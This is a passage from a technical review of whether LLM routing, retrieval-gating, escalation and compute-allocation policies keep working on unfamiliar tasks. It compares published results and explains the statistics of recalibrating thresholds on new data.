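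This kind of router predicts the outcome of each option. It therefore avoids the main weakness of a threshold on failure risk, which doesn't account for how well the alternative would do.

### Formulas and neighbours

A *parametric* router reduces its training data to a fixed set of weights. The simplest kind, a linear router, multiplies each number in the query's embedding by a weight and adds up the products, with separate weights for each model. A matrix factorisation router learns a vector for each model and predicts quality by combining that vector with the query's. A *nearest-neighbour* router keeps the training records and averages each model's results on the k queries closest to the new one.

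Linear and nearest-neighbour routers behave differently on a query far from the training data. In a simple example, the embedding is a single number, h, and the training queries lie between h = 0 and h = 1. Over that range, model A's accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and model B's rises from 0.6 to 0.7. For a new query at h = 3, the linear router extends both lines and predicts −0.3 for A and 0.9 for B. The nearest-neighbour router averages training queries near h = 1 and predicts about 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B. Both routers choose B if cost doesn't matter. If B has to be at least 0.4 more accurate to justify its extra cost, the linear router still chooses B, but the nearest-neighbour router chooses A.

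Neither prediction has much evidence to support it, since no training query resembles the new one. The nearest-neighbour router at least cannot predict an impossible score, and the distance from the query to its neighbours shows how unfamiliar the query is. *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) recommends caution or a fallback when the k-th neighbour is unusually far away.

Li also trained routers on one RouterBench dataset and tested them on others, using 36 pairs of training and test datasets for each router. The score is the area under the curve of quality against cost, with a maximum of 100.

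| Router | Familiar dataset | New dataset | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 76.54 | 73.91 | 2.63 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 73.53 | 70.41 | 3.13 |
| Linear | 77.03 | 73.70 | 3.33 |
| Small neural network | 76.45 | 72.23 | 4.22 |
| Linear matrix factorisation | 76.63 | 69.96 | 6.67 |

Li suggests that nearest-neighbour methods may be inherently more robust to a change of task. The comparison with matrix factorisation supports this, but the plain linear router finished only 0.21 points behind on new datasets, about as much as scores vary between repeated runs on familiar data. The number of neighbours, k, made a bigger difference, 3.5 points. A larger k brings the router closer to always choosing the same model, because every query has the same neighbours when k equals the size of the training set. This may be why k = 100 was safer.

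The table gives only averages, so the fall could be much larger than 2.63 points on some pairs. It also includes no constant policy for comparison, so it doesn't show whether any of the routers was worth using on a new dataset.

### Three unseen tasks

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared routers with constant policies in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*. They trained the routers on five tasks and tested them on three others: MBPP (short Python programs), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage) and HotpotQA.

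The paper's own router, BARP, trains on less information than most. A router in use gets a result only from the model it calls, and BARP trains under the same restriction. For each training query, it picks a model at random according to its current probabilities and combines that model's score and cost into a reward. If the reward is above the batch average, the training step makes that choice more likely for similar queries. Two other routers in the test, RouterDC and GraphRouter, trained on every model's result for every query.

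| Policy | MBPP | HellaSwag | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the smallest model | 34.43 | 25.48 | 27.49 | 29.14 |
| Always the largest model | 68.62 | 83.96 | 40.93 | 64.50 |
| GraphRouter | 64.29 | 70.87 | 22.20 | 52.45 |
| RouterDC | 39.06 | 69.60 | 25.00 | 44.55 |
| BARP | 68.24 | 83.72 | 46.29 | 66.08 |

On the five familiar tasks, RouterDC and GraphRouter already trailed the largest model by an average of 7 and 5 points, respectively. On the new tasks, they trailed it by 20 and 12. On one of the new tasks, HotpotQA, both did worse than always using the smallest model.

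BARP's lead over the largest model comes entirely from HotpotQA, which may not have been very new to it. BARP was trained on Natural Questions, which also consists of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, and it beat the largest model there too, by 43.0 to 29.2. It could have learned from that task that another model is better at this kind of question.

The results don't show that less feedback helps, because the three routers also differ in design, and a router given every model's result could always ignore some of them. The test also leaves out the best single model, which may not be the largest. Averaged over all eight tasks, BARP cost about a seventh as much as the largest model, so it must often have chosen cheaper models that did about as well. Always using one of those models might have performed similarly.

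### Small gains on familiar tasks

Routers have little advantage to begin with. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routers on five benchmarks, using the same data splits. With cost ignored, the five best routers were within 0.22 percentage points of each other on average. RouterDC came within 0.22 points of the best router on RouterBench, which suggests that its training setup partly explains its weak results in BARP's tests.

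Even the best setup on each benchmark scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below perfect hindsight. Lucky guesses can explain some of a gap like this, so Lu and colleagues sampled ten answers from each model on one benchmark and counted a model as right only if most of its answers were correct. Accuracy with perfect hindsight fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. The models therefore differ in stable ways that the routers could not predict from the query.

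The routers mostly learned which models are strong overall. Leading routers chose different models on up to 70% of queries, but the accuracy of any two typically differed by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, because each was right where the other was wrong about equally often. Thirteen times as much training data, a larger text encoder and fine-tuning raised the accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 points on average. Nearest-neighbour routing, with the extra data and the larger encoder but no fine-tuning, matched their average of 69.4%.

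In *LLMRouterBench*, the top routers improved average accuracy by up to 4% in relative terms over the best single model, GPT-5, or matched GPT-5 at up to 31.7% lower cost. These figures are favourable because they use each router's best setting, chosen in hindsight. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, although it chose from a different set of models.

In a separate test with 20 small models, the leading routers did about as well as a rule that sends every question in a dataset to the model that does best on that dataset. Much of their gain may therefore come from distinguishing broad types of question, such as mathematics and code, and very little from matching individual questions to models. On questions that at most three of the 20 models got right, two of the leading routers succeeded less than a quarter of the time.

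A router that relies on recognising familiar kinds of task has no match for a new kind. Torti and colleagues show the consequence most clearly on SPROUT. The table gives average answer quality, ignoring cost. Avengers-Pro, which had the best balance of accuracy and cost in *LLMRouterBench*, clusters training queries and looks up which models did well in the clusters nearest a new query. Ridge regression is a linear router with a penalty on large weights.

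| Policy | RouterBench, familiar | RouterBench, held out | SPROUT, familiar | SPROUT, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.7922 | 0.7921 | 0.8434 | 0.8445 |
| Best model for each known family | 0.7925 | – | 0.8614 | – |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.7925 | 0.7900 | 0.8665 | 0.8035 |
| Avengers-Pro | 0.7913 | 0.7905 | 0.8648 | 0.7891 |
| Ridge regression | 0.7941 | 0.7921 | 0.8665 | 0.8328 |

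On familiar SPROUT families, the nearest-neighbour router beat the single model by 2.3 points, and knowing the family alone gave 78% of that gain. On held-out families, the router did 4.1 points worse than the single model. On RouterBench, routing could gain almost nothing over the single model, even on familiar families. The ridge router matched the single model on held-out families, most likely by choosing it for every query.

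None of Torti and colleagues' routers beat the best single model on held-out families when cost was ignored. To do so, a router has to find queries that the best model gets wrong and a weaker model gets right. Saving money is easier, because the router only has to find queries that a cheap model answers well enough.

The ridge results also weaken the case for nearest neighbours. Averaged over all cost penalties, ridge regression beat the nearest-neighbour router on held-out families by 0.0181 on RouterBench and 0.0145 on SPROUT.

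### Why the nearest neighbours mislead

When Torti and colleagues removed a query's own family from the training data, a single other family supplied, on average, 78% of the query's 100 nearest neighbours on RouterBench and 84% on SPROUT.

The training family that supplied the most neighbours was rarely the most useful one. For each held-out family and cost penalty, the team identified the training family that best predicted the differences between the candidate models. That family also supplied the most neighbours in 7 of 91 cases on RouterBench and 21 of 78 on SPROUT, compared with about 15 and 16 if a family were picked at random. The cases overlap heavily because each held-out family appears at 13 penalties, but closeness in meaning was a poor guide to which models would do well.

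GSM8K's neighbours, for example, came mainly from MMLU, which also has mathematics questions. But MMLU is multiple choice, while GSM8K requires a worked solution, so the quality and cost of a model's answers can be very different on the two.

Torti and colleagues then replaced the text encoder with activations from a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, taken at the last token of the prompt. The share of neighbours with the same answer format (multiple choice or free text) rose from 76% to nearly 100% on RouterBench and from 59% to 90% on SPROUT. The nearest-neighbour router's average utility on held-out families rose from 0.6615 to 0.7007 on RouterBench and from 0.7529 to 0.7731 on SPROUT, beating the best single model on both.

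Answer format explains much of the improvement on RouterBench but not on SPROUT. Keeping the old encoder and allowing only neighbours with the same format gave 0.6974 on RouterBench, close to the full improvement, and 0.7584 on SPROUT. Swapping in only the new cost predictions achieved nearly all of the gain on RouterBench (0.6965), while most of the gain on SPROUT came from better quality predictions.

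The change did not help everywhere. On MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, average utility fell from 0.550 to 0.515. With cost ignored, the new router's quality on held-out RouterBench families was 0.7854, slightly lower than with the old encoder.

### Retrieval gates

Adaptive-RAG (Jeong et al., 2024) is an early gate trained on the query. A T5-based classifier estimates how complex a question is, which determines whether the model answers without searching, searches once, or alternates between searching and reasoning. The classifier needs only the question, whereas a gate based on token entropy needs the model to draft part of an answer first.

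*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to search: eight published systems, including Adaptive-RAG, and 27 uncertainty scores. All of them used Llama-3.1-8B and a Wikipedia index, with 500 test questions from each of six datasets. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the correct answer. The last column is for a gate that searches at most once, based on the average entropy of the answer's tokens.

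| Dataset | Never search | Search once | Search repeatedly | Adaptive-RAG | Entropy gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 37.8 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 41.4 | 41.0 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 14.0 | 10.0 |

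Adaptive-RAG chooses among three treatments, and it beat all three only on MuSiQue, by one question out of 500. Its high score on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need facts from several pages, comes from searching repeatedly, not from choosing well. The classifier did reduce the number of searches on that dataset, to an average of 2.6 per question, compared with 4.4 when the system searched repeatedly for every question.

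On five datasets, the entropy gate scored within 0.4 points of searching once for every question, because it searched for at least 88% of them. It skipped most searches only on TriviaQA, where it scored higher than both never searching and always searching once.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured how well each method separated questions the model could answer alone from those it could not. Across methods, this ability did not correlate significantly with the quality of the final answers. DRAGIN, which searches partway through an answer when the model is unsure of a word, was often among the most accurate systems but was poor at making this distinction.

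### How answers can stay good when the gate fails

A gate can therefore lose most of its ability to tell known from unknown on a new task with little effect on accuracy. It affects accuracy only on questions where searching changes whether the answer is right. On MuSiQue, for example, the model was right on 10.6% of questions without a search and 10.0% with one. Even if these two sets of questions didn't overlap, the model would be wrong either way on at least 79% of questions. The gate's decisions on those questions affect its measured ability to tell known from unknown, but not accuracy.

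Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, derive an exact limit on what a gate can add. Let r be the share of questions that searching rescues, meaning that the model is wrong without documents and right with them. Let d be the share it damages. A perfect gate is right whenever either option is right, so

accuracy of a perfect gate = accuracy of never searching + r = accuracy of always searching + d.

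It therefore beats the better of the two constant policies by the smaller of r and d. The table gives two of their settings with Qwen3-8B and five retrieved passages. In the first, the passages come from a small pool that usually contains the answer, and in the second they come from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages.

| Setting | Never search | Always search | Rescued | Damaged | Perfect gate |
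|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, small pool | 23.7% | 65.9% | 44.3% | 2.1% | 68.0% |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% | 68.8% |

Suppose a gate cannot tell known from unknown questions on the first task and searches for a random 95% of questions. Its accuracy would be 0.95 × 65.9 + 0.05 × 23.7 = 63.8%, only about 4 points below a perfect gate. Its AUROC for telling known from unknown would be 0.5, compared with 1 for the perfect gate.

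This depends on the gate still searching on most questions. If it searched on a random half of them, accuracy would drop to 44.8%. A transferred gate therefore wastes searches if it has become too cautious and gives wrong answers if it has become too confident.

On the second task, a gate that chose at random when to search would get about 55% accuracy, whatever share of questions it searched for. A perfect gate would be almost 14 points better, even though accuracy looks stable here too. In Dong and colleagues' tests on familiar data, a real gate based on the model's confidence achieved some of that gain. With a limit of two passages per question on average, it beat the best policy that ignores the question by 5.1 points on the second task and by an insignificant 0.2 on the first. A gate that stopped working after transfer would therefore lose about 5 points on the second task and almost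 nothing on the first.

A poor gate can also slow the system down, which accuracy doesn't measure. The confidence gate needs a complete answer from the model before it can decide whether to search, and with Qwen3-8B this took nearly as long as answering with one passage. Dong and colleagues estimate that the gate would have to skip between 73% and 94% of searches, depending on the setting, to be faster than always retrieving one passage. A classifier that uses only the question avoids most of this delay.

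Deciding how much to retrieve is harder than deciding whether to retrieve. The model's confidence predicted whether a first passage would help or harm with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.74, but its AUROCs for predicting the effect of going from one passage to five were only 0.44 to 0.58. A combination of several signals available before the search, including question length, predicted the effect of the extra passages no better.

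## Policies trained into the model or found by search

Most of the policies described so far decide from a single snapshot, such as a confidence score, a set of activations or an embedding of the query. Richer policies follow the model's confidence through a whole answer, have the language model trained to make the decision itself, or use a program that a language model has written. These policies can represent much more than a cut-off can, so they can also overfit the training tasks in more ways.

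### A controller that follows confidence over time

In *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026) present CoRefine, a controller that decides whether a model should keep its answer or try again. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a full answer to a mathematics problem, and the system records how concentrated the model's probabilities are at each token.
2. The system divides this sequence, often 5,000 to 20,000 values long, into 16 stretches and averages each one.
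3. A network with about 211,000 parameters uses the 16 averages to choose between accepting the answer, rechecking the reasoning and trying a different approach.
4. Unless the network accepts the answer, the model gets a summary of its earlier attempts and tries again, up to 20 times.

An overall average would hide how confidence changes over the sequence. With Qwen3-32B, wrong answers had higher confidence than right ones early on (18.3 against 17.9 on CoRefine's scale) but lower confidence near the end (15.8 against 17.0).

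To test transfer, Jin and colleagues trained four controllers, each on 228 traces from a different mathematics competition. The controllers chose the labelled action 95.4% of the time on their own competition and 94.6% on the others. The lowest transfer accuracy was 90.2%. Each test set had only about 34 traces, so one error changes accuracy by about 3 points, and a gap of 0.8 points is too small to measure. The tasks were also very similar, since one model wrote all the traces and every problem was competition mathematics.

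A controller that usually chooses the labelled action may not solve more problems. One version chose the labelled action on 83% to 84% of validation traces, but in use it accepted the first answer to every problem. Its training traces came from runs that forced the model to make many attempts, and average confidence fell from 15.65 on the first attempt to 8 or 9 from the third onward, so an ordinary first attempt looked very confident by comparison. Adjusting for the attempt number made the controller retry some problems, but one adjusted version solved only 46.7% of the problems from HMMT, the hardest competition, compared with 60.0% for the standard controller.

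Jin and colleagues trained a new controller for biology questions that had an extra "insufficient information" option. Models were more confident when they chose this option than when they answered correctly. The new controller raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 3.4% to 16.3%, well below the 38.5% the model reached without the extra option. The training traces came from the same 205 questions, so this did not test the controller on new ones. CoRefine also did less well as a baseline in the varied agent environments used to test DIAL, although DIAL had training data from each of them.

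### Fine-tuning a model to weigh costs

A language model can also make the decision itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, asked models to make a prediction and then either act on it or escalate to a person. Their four main domains were:

- whether a guest would keep a hotel booking
- whether a lender approved a loan
- whether people had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic
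- which of two films a viewer rated higher.

Each prompt included the accuracy of a simple prediction rule on similar cases, for example that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 had been approved.

If a wrong action is R times as bad as escalating, Chow's rule sets the confidence cut-off at 1 − 1/R, which is 75% for R = 4.

When the prompt did not mention costs, each model behaved as if it had its own escalation threshold. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at a stated accuracy of 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Replacing one model with another can therefore change the threshold, even though it isn't written anywhere in the system's code.

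The next table shows how often two models made the best decision at R = 4.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation. For a stated accuracy of 91% and R = 4, the expected cost of acting is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36. Escalating costs 1, so the model acts. At 70% accuracy, the expected cost of acting is 1.2, so the model escalates. The training data covered hotels, loans and comments, with cost ratios (R) of 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50.

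The fine-tuned model made the best decision every time on films, a domain absent from its training. Its lowest score across all four domains and three ways of describing the costs was 98.3%. These results are much better than those from prompting, but films were the only new domain, and the tests used the same six cost ratios as the training.

The model also depends on the accuracy stated in the prompt. Without it, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly on the wrong number. Its share of best decisions fell to about 84% on hotels and loans. At R = 50 the cut-off is 98%, so the model escalates for any number in that range, which is usually right. At R = 4 the cut-off is 75%, and the model made the best decision only 48% to 68% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model a rule that works in a new domain, but not how to estimate its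 chance of being right there.

### More data for some tasks and not others

More training data does not necessarily help with tasks unlike those it covers. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained models that give a probability for each possible answer to a decision, such as whether a tool call is valid. Their 4-billion-parameter model had already trained on about 2.7 million examples when they added data on rating, safety, preference and logic. Results improved by 8.6 points on 18 tasks of these kinds but by only 0.3 points on other kinds of task.

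A change to the model's architecture helped more widely. Normally, the model processes each part of a prompt using only the text before it. Letting some layers use the later text as well improved results by 3.0 points on 16 tasks whose families were missing from the second stage of training.

Some StartLux models also have a fixed gate. If the most probable answer has a probability below 0.9, the model reasons before giving its final probabilities. Zhuang and colleagues set this threshold using data similar to the training data, then tested it on DecisionPivot, a benchmark of generated problems that they had not used to choose any settings. The largest model answered 39% of the problems without reasoning, with 96% accuracy. On the rest, reasoning raised accuracy from 57% to 93%.

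The gate worked well partly because reasoning rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one. It corrected about 87% of the wrong answers (1,783) and spoiled about 3% of the right ones (94). If token use is ignored, the break-even formula for repair shows that reasoning was worthwhile for any answer with less than about a 96% chance of being right. Setting the cut-off somewhat too high on such a task mostly wastes tokens.

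Accuracy at a given confidence score can also change while the task stays the same. When a 9-billion-parameter StartLux model gave individual answers a confidence of 80% to 90%, 92% of them were right. When the system instead picked the highest-scoring of 32 candidate answers, only 78% of the selected answers in that range were right. Picking the highest score favours answers that the model has overrated, so developers need to calibrate scores on the answers the whole system returns.

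### Reinforcement learning on bandit problems

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the results of its decisions instead of showing it which decisions are right. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on *bandit problems*, in which the model repeatedly chooses between several options, usually five, each with an unknown average payout. The model has to try enough options to find a good one without wasting too many choices. Regret here is the running total of the gap between the best option's true average payout and that of the chosen option.

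A standard algorithm for this problem, UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the option with the highest value of

average payout so far + 0.5√(ln t / n),

where t is the number of choices so far and n is the number of times the algorithm has picked that option. The second term is a bonus for options it has rarely tried.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned some models on written-out UCB calculations and trained others by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on payouts, the options' true averages or agreement with UCB. Training used 50 choices per problem, and the tests ran to 300. All the methods brought the 7-billion-parameter models to roughly the level of standard algorithms on familiar kinds of payout.

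The models that had learned from payouts or true averages varied more in their worst cases on a new kind of payout. The model fine-tuned on payouts of 0 or 1 failed more clearly. Its worst-case regret was poor when payouts followed a bell curve and could be negative. It made systematic errors in calculations with negative numbers, which its training data had never contained. A model fine-tuned the same way on bell-curve payouts followed UCB well on both kinds. The model rewarded for agreeing with UCB also remained robust, so neither reinforcement learning nor fine-tuning was always the safer choice.

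Good average results could hide a tendency to stop picking the best option. On familiar bell-curve payouts, the model rewarded for agreeing with UCB picked the best option 85.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for UCB itself. But in six of 64 runs (9.4%), it never picked the best option after the 150th choice, compared with three runs (4.7%) for UCB and none for the untrained model. These counts are small, so the difference from UCB may be due to chance.

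However, in its written reasoning, the model usually replaced ln t in the UCB formula with ln(n + 1), which may be the cause. For an option picked twice, UCB's bonus rises from 0.70 after 50 choices to 0.84 after 300, so UCB eventually tries it again. The model's bonus stays at 0.37, so the model may never retry an option after two unlucky payouts.

### A model built to fail on new tasks

Training can also make a model worse at questions it was able to answer. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model to show how this can happen:

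1. They took a set of multiple-choice science questions and made two copies, one labelled A and the other labelled B.
2. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to respond as one of two characters with about equal probability. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse.
3. They used reinforcement learning to reward right answers to questions labelled A, with no training on label B.

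Training on label A raised accuracy from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and lowered it from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect.

A simple calculation explains the result. Suppose the model responds as Alice with probability w, and each character is right on 60% of the questions it answers. Accuracy is then 0.6w on label A and 0.6(1 − w) on label B. Training on label A rewards a higher w, and as w approaches 1, accuracy on label B approaches zero. The reward does not depend on accuracy on label B, so nothing in the training prevents this. Barzdukas and colleagues prove more generally that training removes every component policy that earns less than the highest reward on the training tasks.

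Training on more labels did not solve the problem. In a larger version with six labels, the model started as a mixture of 20 policies, each answering questions with three of the labels. After training on three labels, accuracy was about 60% on those and zero on the other three. No policy in the mixture answered questions with all six labels, so training could not select one that did.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can cause this failure, but not how often it does. Barzdukas and colleagues planted the refusals in the model and tied them to obvious labels. Results were similar with models of up to 27 billion parameters and with two real benchmarks in place of the labels, but the researchers had planted the refusals in those models too. In ordinary training, the frequency of such failures depends on how often models already contain policies that behave differently on training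 tasks and other tasks, which the experiment did not measure. Estimating the frequency would require testing many ordinarily trained models on held-out tasks. BARP, the router trained by reinforcement learning on five tasks, showed no such collapse on three others.

### Searching for a program by offline replay

Instead of training a network, a developer can have a language model write the decision policy as code. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Improving LLMs*, do this with AutoTTS, which searches for programs that control how much a model reasons. Running the model afresh for every candidate program would be expensive, so AutoTTS tests them by *offline replay*:

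1. Before the search, the model writes 128 chains of reasoning for each problem. The system records the answer the model would give after every 500 tokens.
2. A candidate program decides when to start another chain, continue one, check its current answer, drop it or give a final answer. Each decision reveals more of the recorded material, so the model writes nothing new.
3. The system calculates the program's accuracy and the number of tokens it would have used.
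4. A coding agent, Claude Code, studies the results and a record of the program's decisions, then writes an improved program.

The search ran for five rounds and cost $39.90. Replay works here because the program decides only how much of each chain the system uses. An action that changes what the model writes next, such as giving it a hint, would need new recordings.

Zheng and colleagues ran their search on 2024 AIME problems and tested the final program on 2025 AIME and HMMT problems. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out problems and tokens used per problem. Adaptive voting samples chains one at a time and stops when their answers agree strongly enough, with a fixed cut-off of 0.95.

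| Model | Vote over 64 chains | Adaptive voting | AutoTTS, smaller budget | AutoTTS, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23.2% / 914,000 | 23.2% / 617,000 | 21.8% / 254,000 | 24.6% / 481,000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.3% / 1,094,000 | 34.3% / 594,000 | 38.6% / 344,000 | 40.6% / 646,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.1% / 1,128,000 | 60.2% / 333,000 | 59.8% / 349,000 | 60.5% / 649,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.8% / 1,196,000 | 62.8% / 486,000 | 61.1% / 379,000 | 62.7% / 711,000 |

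With every model, the program used far fewer tokens than voting over 64 chains, but it clearly improved accuracy only with Qwen3-1.7B. With Qwen3-4B, adaptive voting was slightly more accurate than AutoTTS at its smaller budget and used slightly fewer tokens. Some of the gains were specific to the problems used in the search. With Qwen3-8B, AutoTTS at its larger budget beat voting over 64 chains by 5.4 points on the 2024 AIME but had no advantage on the held-out problems.

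In one test outside mathematics, with Qwen3-1.7B on GPQA, the smaller budget used 70% fewer tokens than voting over 64 chains and was about as accurate (41.6% against 41.3%).

To limit overfitting, Zheng and colleagues required each program to derive all its internal settings from a single number that controls the budget. Without this requirement, the search produced a program that used 84% fewer tokens and was 4.1 points less accurate on average. They attribute the loss to overfitting, but accuracy fell by 4.5 points on the search problems and by 3.2 and 4.6 points on the two held-out sets. An overfitted program should have done relatively well on the search problems, so this one seems to have stopped too early on both the search problems and the held-out sets.

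A follow-up system, PersonTTS, adds the user's requirements to the program's inputs. In *From Pareto to Preference*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave it a minimum accuracy, a maximum delay and a maximum cost. On held-out problems with new sets of requirements, its programs met all three 84% of the time on AIME and 77% on HMMT, while AutoTTS's programs did so at most 36% of the time. The comparison favours PersonTTS because it runs a new search for each set of requirements and AutoTTS was not designed to limit delay. PersonTTS's success rate was about 13 points lower on the held-out problems than on those used for the search.

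### A brittle program and a robust portfolio

In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) ran a wider test of programs found by search, using a simulated steel mill that thins a hot slab in several passes. Before each pass, a program written by a language model sets how much to thin the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll it.

Siboni and colleagues scored 174 programs on 81 cases similar to those used in the search, then on 42 shifted cases, such as thicker slabs and thinner targets. The programs' rankings on the two sets of cases had a correlation of 0.94 in a pool of 156 programs and 0.67 in a pool of 18. A program's score on familiar cases was therefore a good guide to its relative performance on the shifted ones, at least in the larger pool.

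The best program the search found, which belonged to the smaller pool, failed to finish 5 of the 42 shifted cases, while a simple hand-written rule failed on only 2. A correlation across a whole pool is weak evidence of whether the pool's top program has a rare fault.

In one failed case, the program had to thin a slab to 2 mm and reached 5.400015 mm. The mill could remove at most 3.4 mm in a pass, 0.000015 mm too little to finish, so the program skipped its finishing step and output a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same and the program output the same reduction until it ran out of passes. Siboni and colleagues had proved that none of the 174 programs would make a slab too thin, but had not required the programs to make progress.

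They also built a portfolio of four programs from each pool, chosen to do well on different familiar cases. For each new job, the simulator runs all four and keeps the best result. The portfolio from the smaller pool failed on one shifted case, and the one from the larger pool completed all 42.

This robustness depends on a simulator that shows the result before the mill acts. A language-model system can run four stopping rules on one question, but it usually has no way to check which of the resulting answers is right. The method would transfer more easily to tasks with a reliable check, such as writing code that has a good set of tests.

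### Similarity, variety and inputs

The simplest explanation for the good results of CoRefine and AutoTTS is that the tasks were similar, since their main tests moved between mathematics competitions. Little may carry over between less similar tasks, as in the StartLux experiment, where the extra data added only 0.3 points outside the families it covered.

The bandit study is better evidence for variety in training, because it compares the same fine-tuning method on two kinds of payout. The model trained on both positive and negative payouts could handle payouts of 0 and 1, but the model trained only on 0 and 1 could not handle negative ones. Variety in training is therefore useful when it covers whatever will change later. More examples with payouts of 0 and 1 would not have taught the second model to calculate with negative numbers.

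A policy can have less to learn about each task if it is given the relevant costs and evidence. UCB needs only average payouts and counts, so the same calculation works for any kind of payout. The model trained on escalation decisions needed only a stated accuracy and a cost ratio, so it could make decisions about films without being trained on film data. But in the escalation study, the stated accuracy came from a decision tree fitted to recorded outcomes in each domain, including films, so the policy still relied on labelled data from the new task.

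## Adapting a policy to a new task

The escalation model relied on recorded outcomes from its new task, and most ways of adapting a policy need something similar. Labelled examples are the most useful. Developers without them may still have unlabelled questions, or feedback that arrives once the system is in use, but some have neither.

### With labelled examples

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold again using labelled answers from the new task. Suppose a threshold accepts n labelled answers and all of them are right. If 5% of the answers it accepts were wrong in the long run, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. So 59 accepted answers with no errors support the claim that the error rate is below 5%, at 95% confidence. Supporting the same claim for 1% takes 299 such answers.

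A good threshold can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 2%, there is only a 30% chance that all 59 answers are right. Allowing one error requires labeling 93 accepted answers, and allowing four requires 181. With 181, the same threshold passes about 70% of the time.

These are counts of accepted answers, so certifying a policy that rarely accepts takes many more questions. Collecting 59 accepted answers takes about 118 questions at 50% coverage and 1,180 at 5%. Hard tasks take the most questions to certify because they need strict thresholds, which lower coverage. In the earlier worked example, accuracy fell to 30%, and bringing the error rate back to 3% left a coverage of 9%. At that coverage, it would take about 660 questions to get 59 accepted answers, and the chance that all 59 were correct would be only 17%.

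Computing scores doesn't require labels, which can save some of this work. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the developer can run all 660 questions and label only the 59 or so that it accepts. Searching for a threshold requires labels across a wider range of scores. Salem and colleagues try 100 candidate thresholds and keep the most permissive one that passes, so a bad threshold has many chances to pass by luck. Even with matching data, Qwen3-4B's measured error rate on ARC-Challenge exceeded the 10% limit in 11% of trials, while the method aims for at most 5%. Noise in the test sets probably explains part of the excess. The developer can remove the risk from searching by choosing the threshold on half the labels and checking it once on the other half.

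The next table shows how many ARC questions Llama-3.1-8B answered after a move from MMLU-Pro, with a 10% error limit.

| Labelled ARC questions | Threshold from ARC labels alone | Threshold from ARC and MMLU-Pro labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 28.8% |
| 25 | 0% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 250 | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 41.7% |

With 25 labels, no threshold can pass, because meeting the 10% limit requires at least 29 accepted answers. With 50, any threshold that passes must accept at least 58% of the labelled questions, so average coverage of 27.7% suggests that more than half the trials ended with no usable threshold. Adding the old labels helped with up to 50 labels, but from 100 onwards the harder MMLU-Pro questions kept the threshold too strict. The comparison includes coverage but not error rates.

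Recalibration also fixed the problem caused by asking Qwen3-4B to reason in steps. A new threshold cut the error rate from 20.3% to 6.7%, though coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Wording the prompt more formally did not require a new threshold.

Mistakes in the labels also affect the threshold. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 85% to 8.5%. Most accepted answers are right, so random flips mostly mark right answers as wrong, which makes the threshold stricter than necessary. A language model that labels answers may instead approve plausible wrong ones, which would make the threshold too permissive.

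None of this improves a score that ranks answers badly. Improving the ranking requires refitting the policy itself, as DIAL does with 50 episodes for each environment and model.

### With unlabelled questions

If the new task has the same kinds of question in different proportions, the developer can reweight the old labels. Each old question x gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

the *density ratio*, which is how much more common such questions are on the new task. Suppose the old data were half easy and half hard, and the new task is 20% easy and 80% hard. The weights are 0.4 and 1.6. If a threshold accepted 100 easy answers with 2 errors and 100 hard ones with 12, its old error rate was 7%. The weighted estimate is

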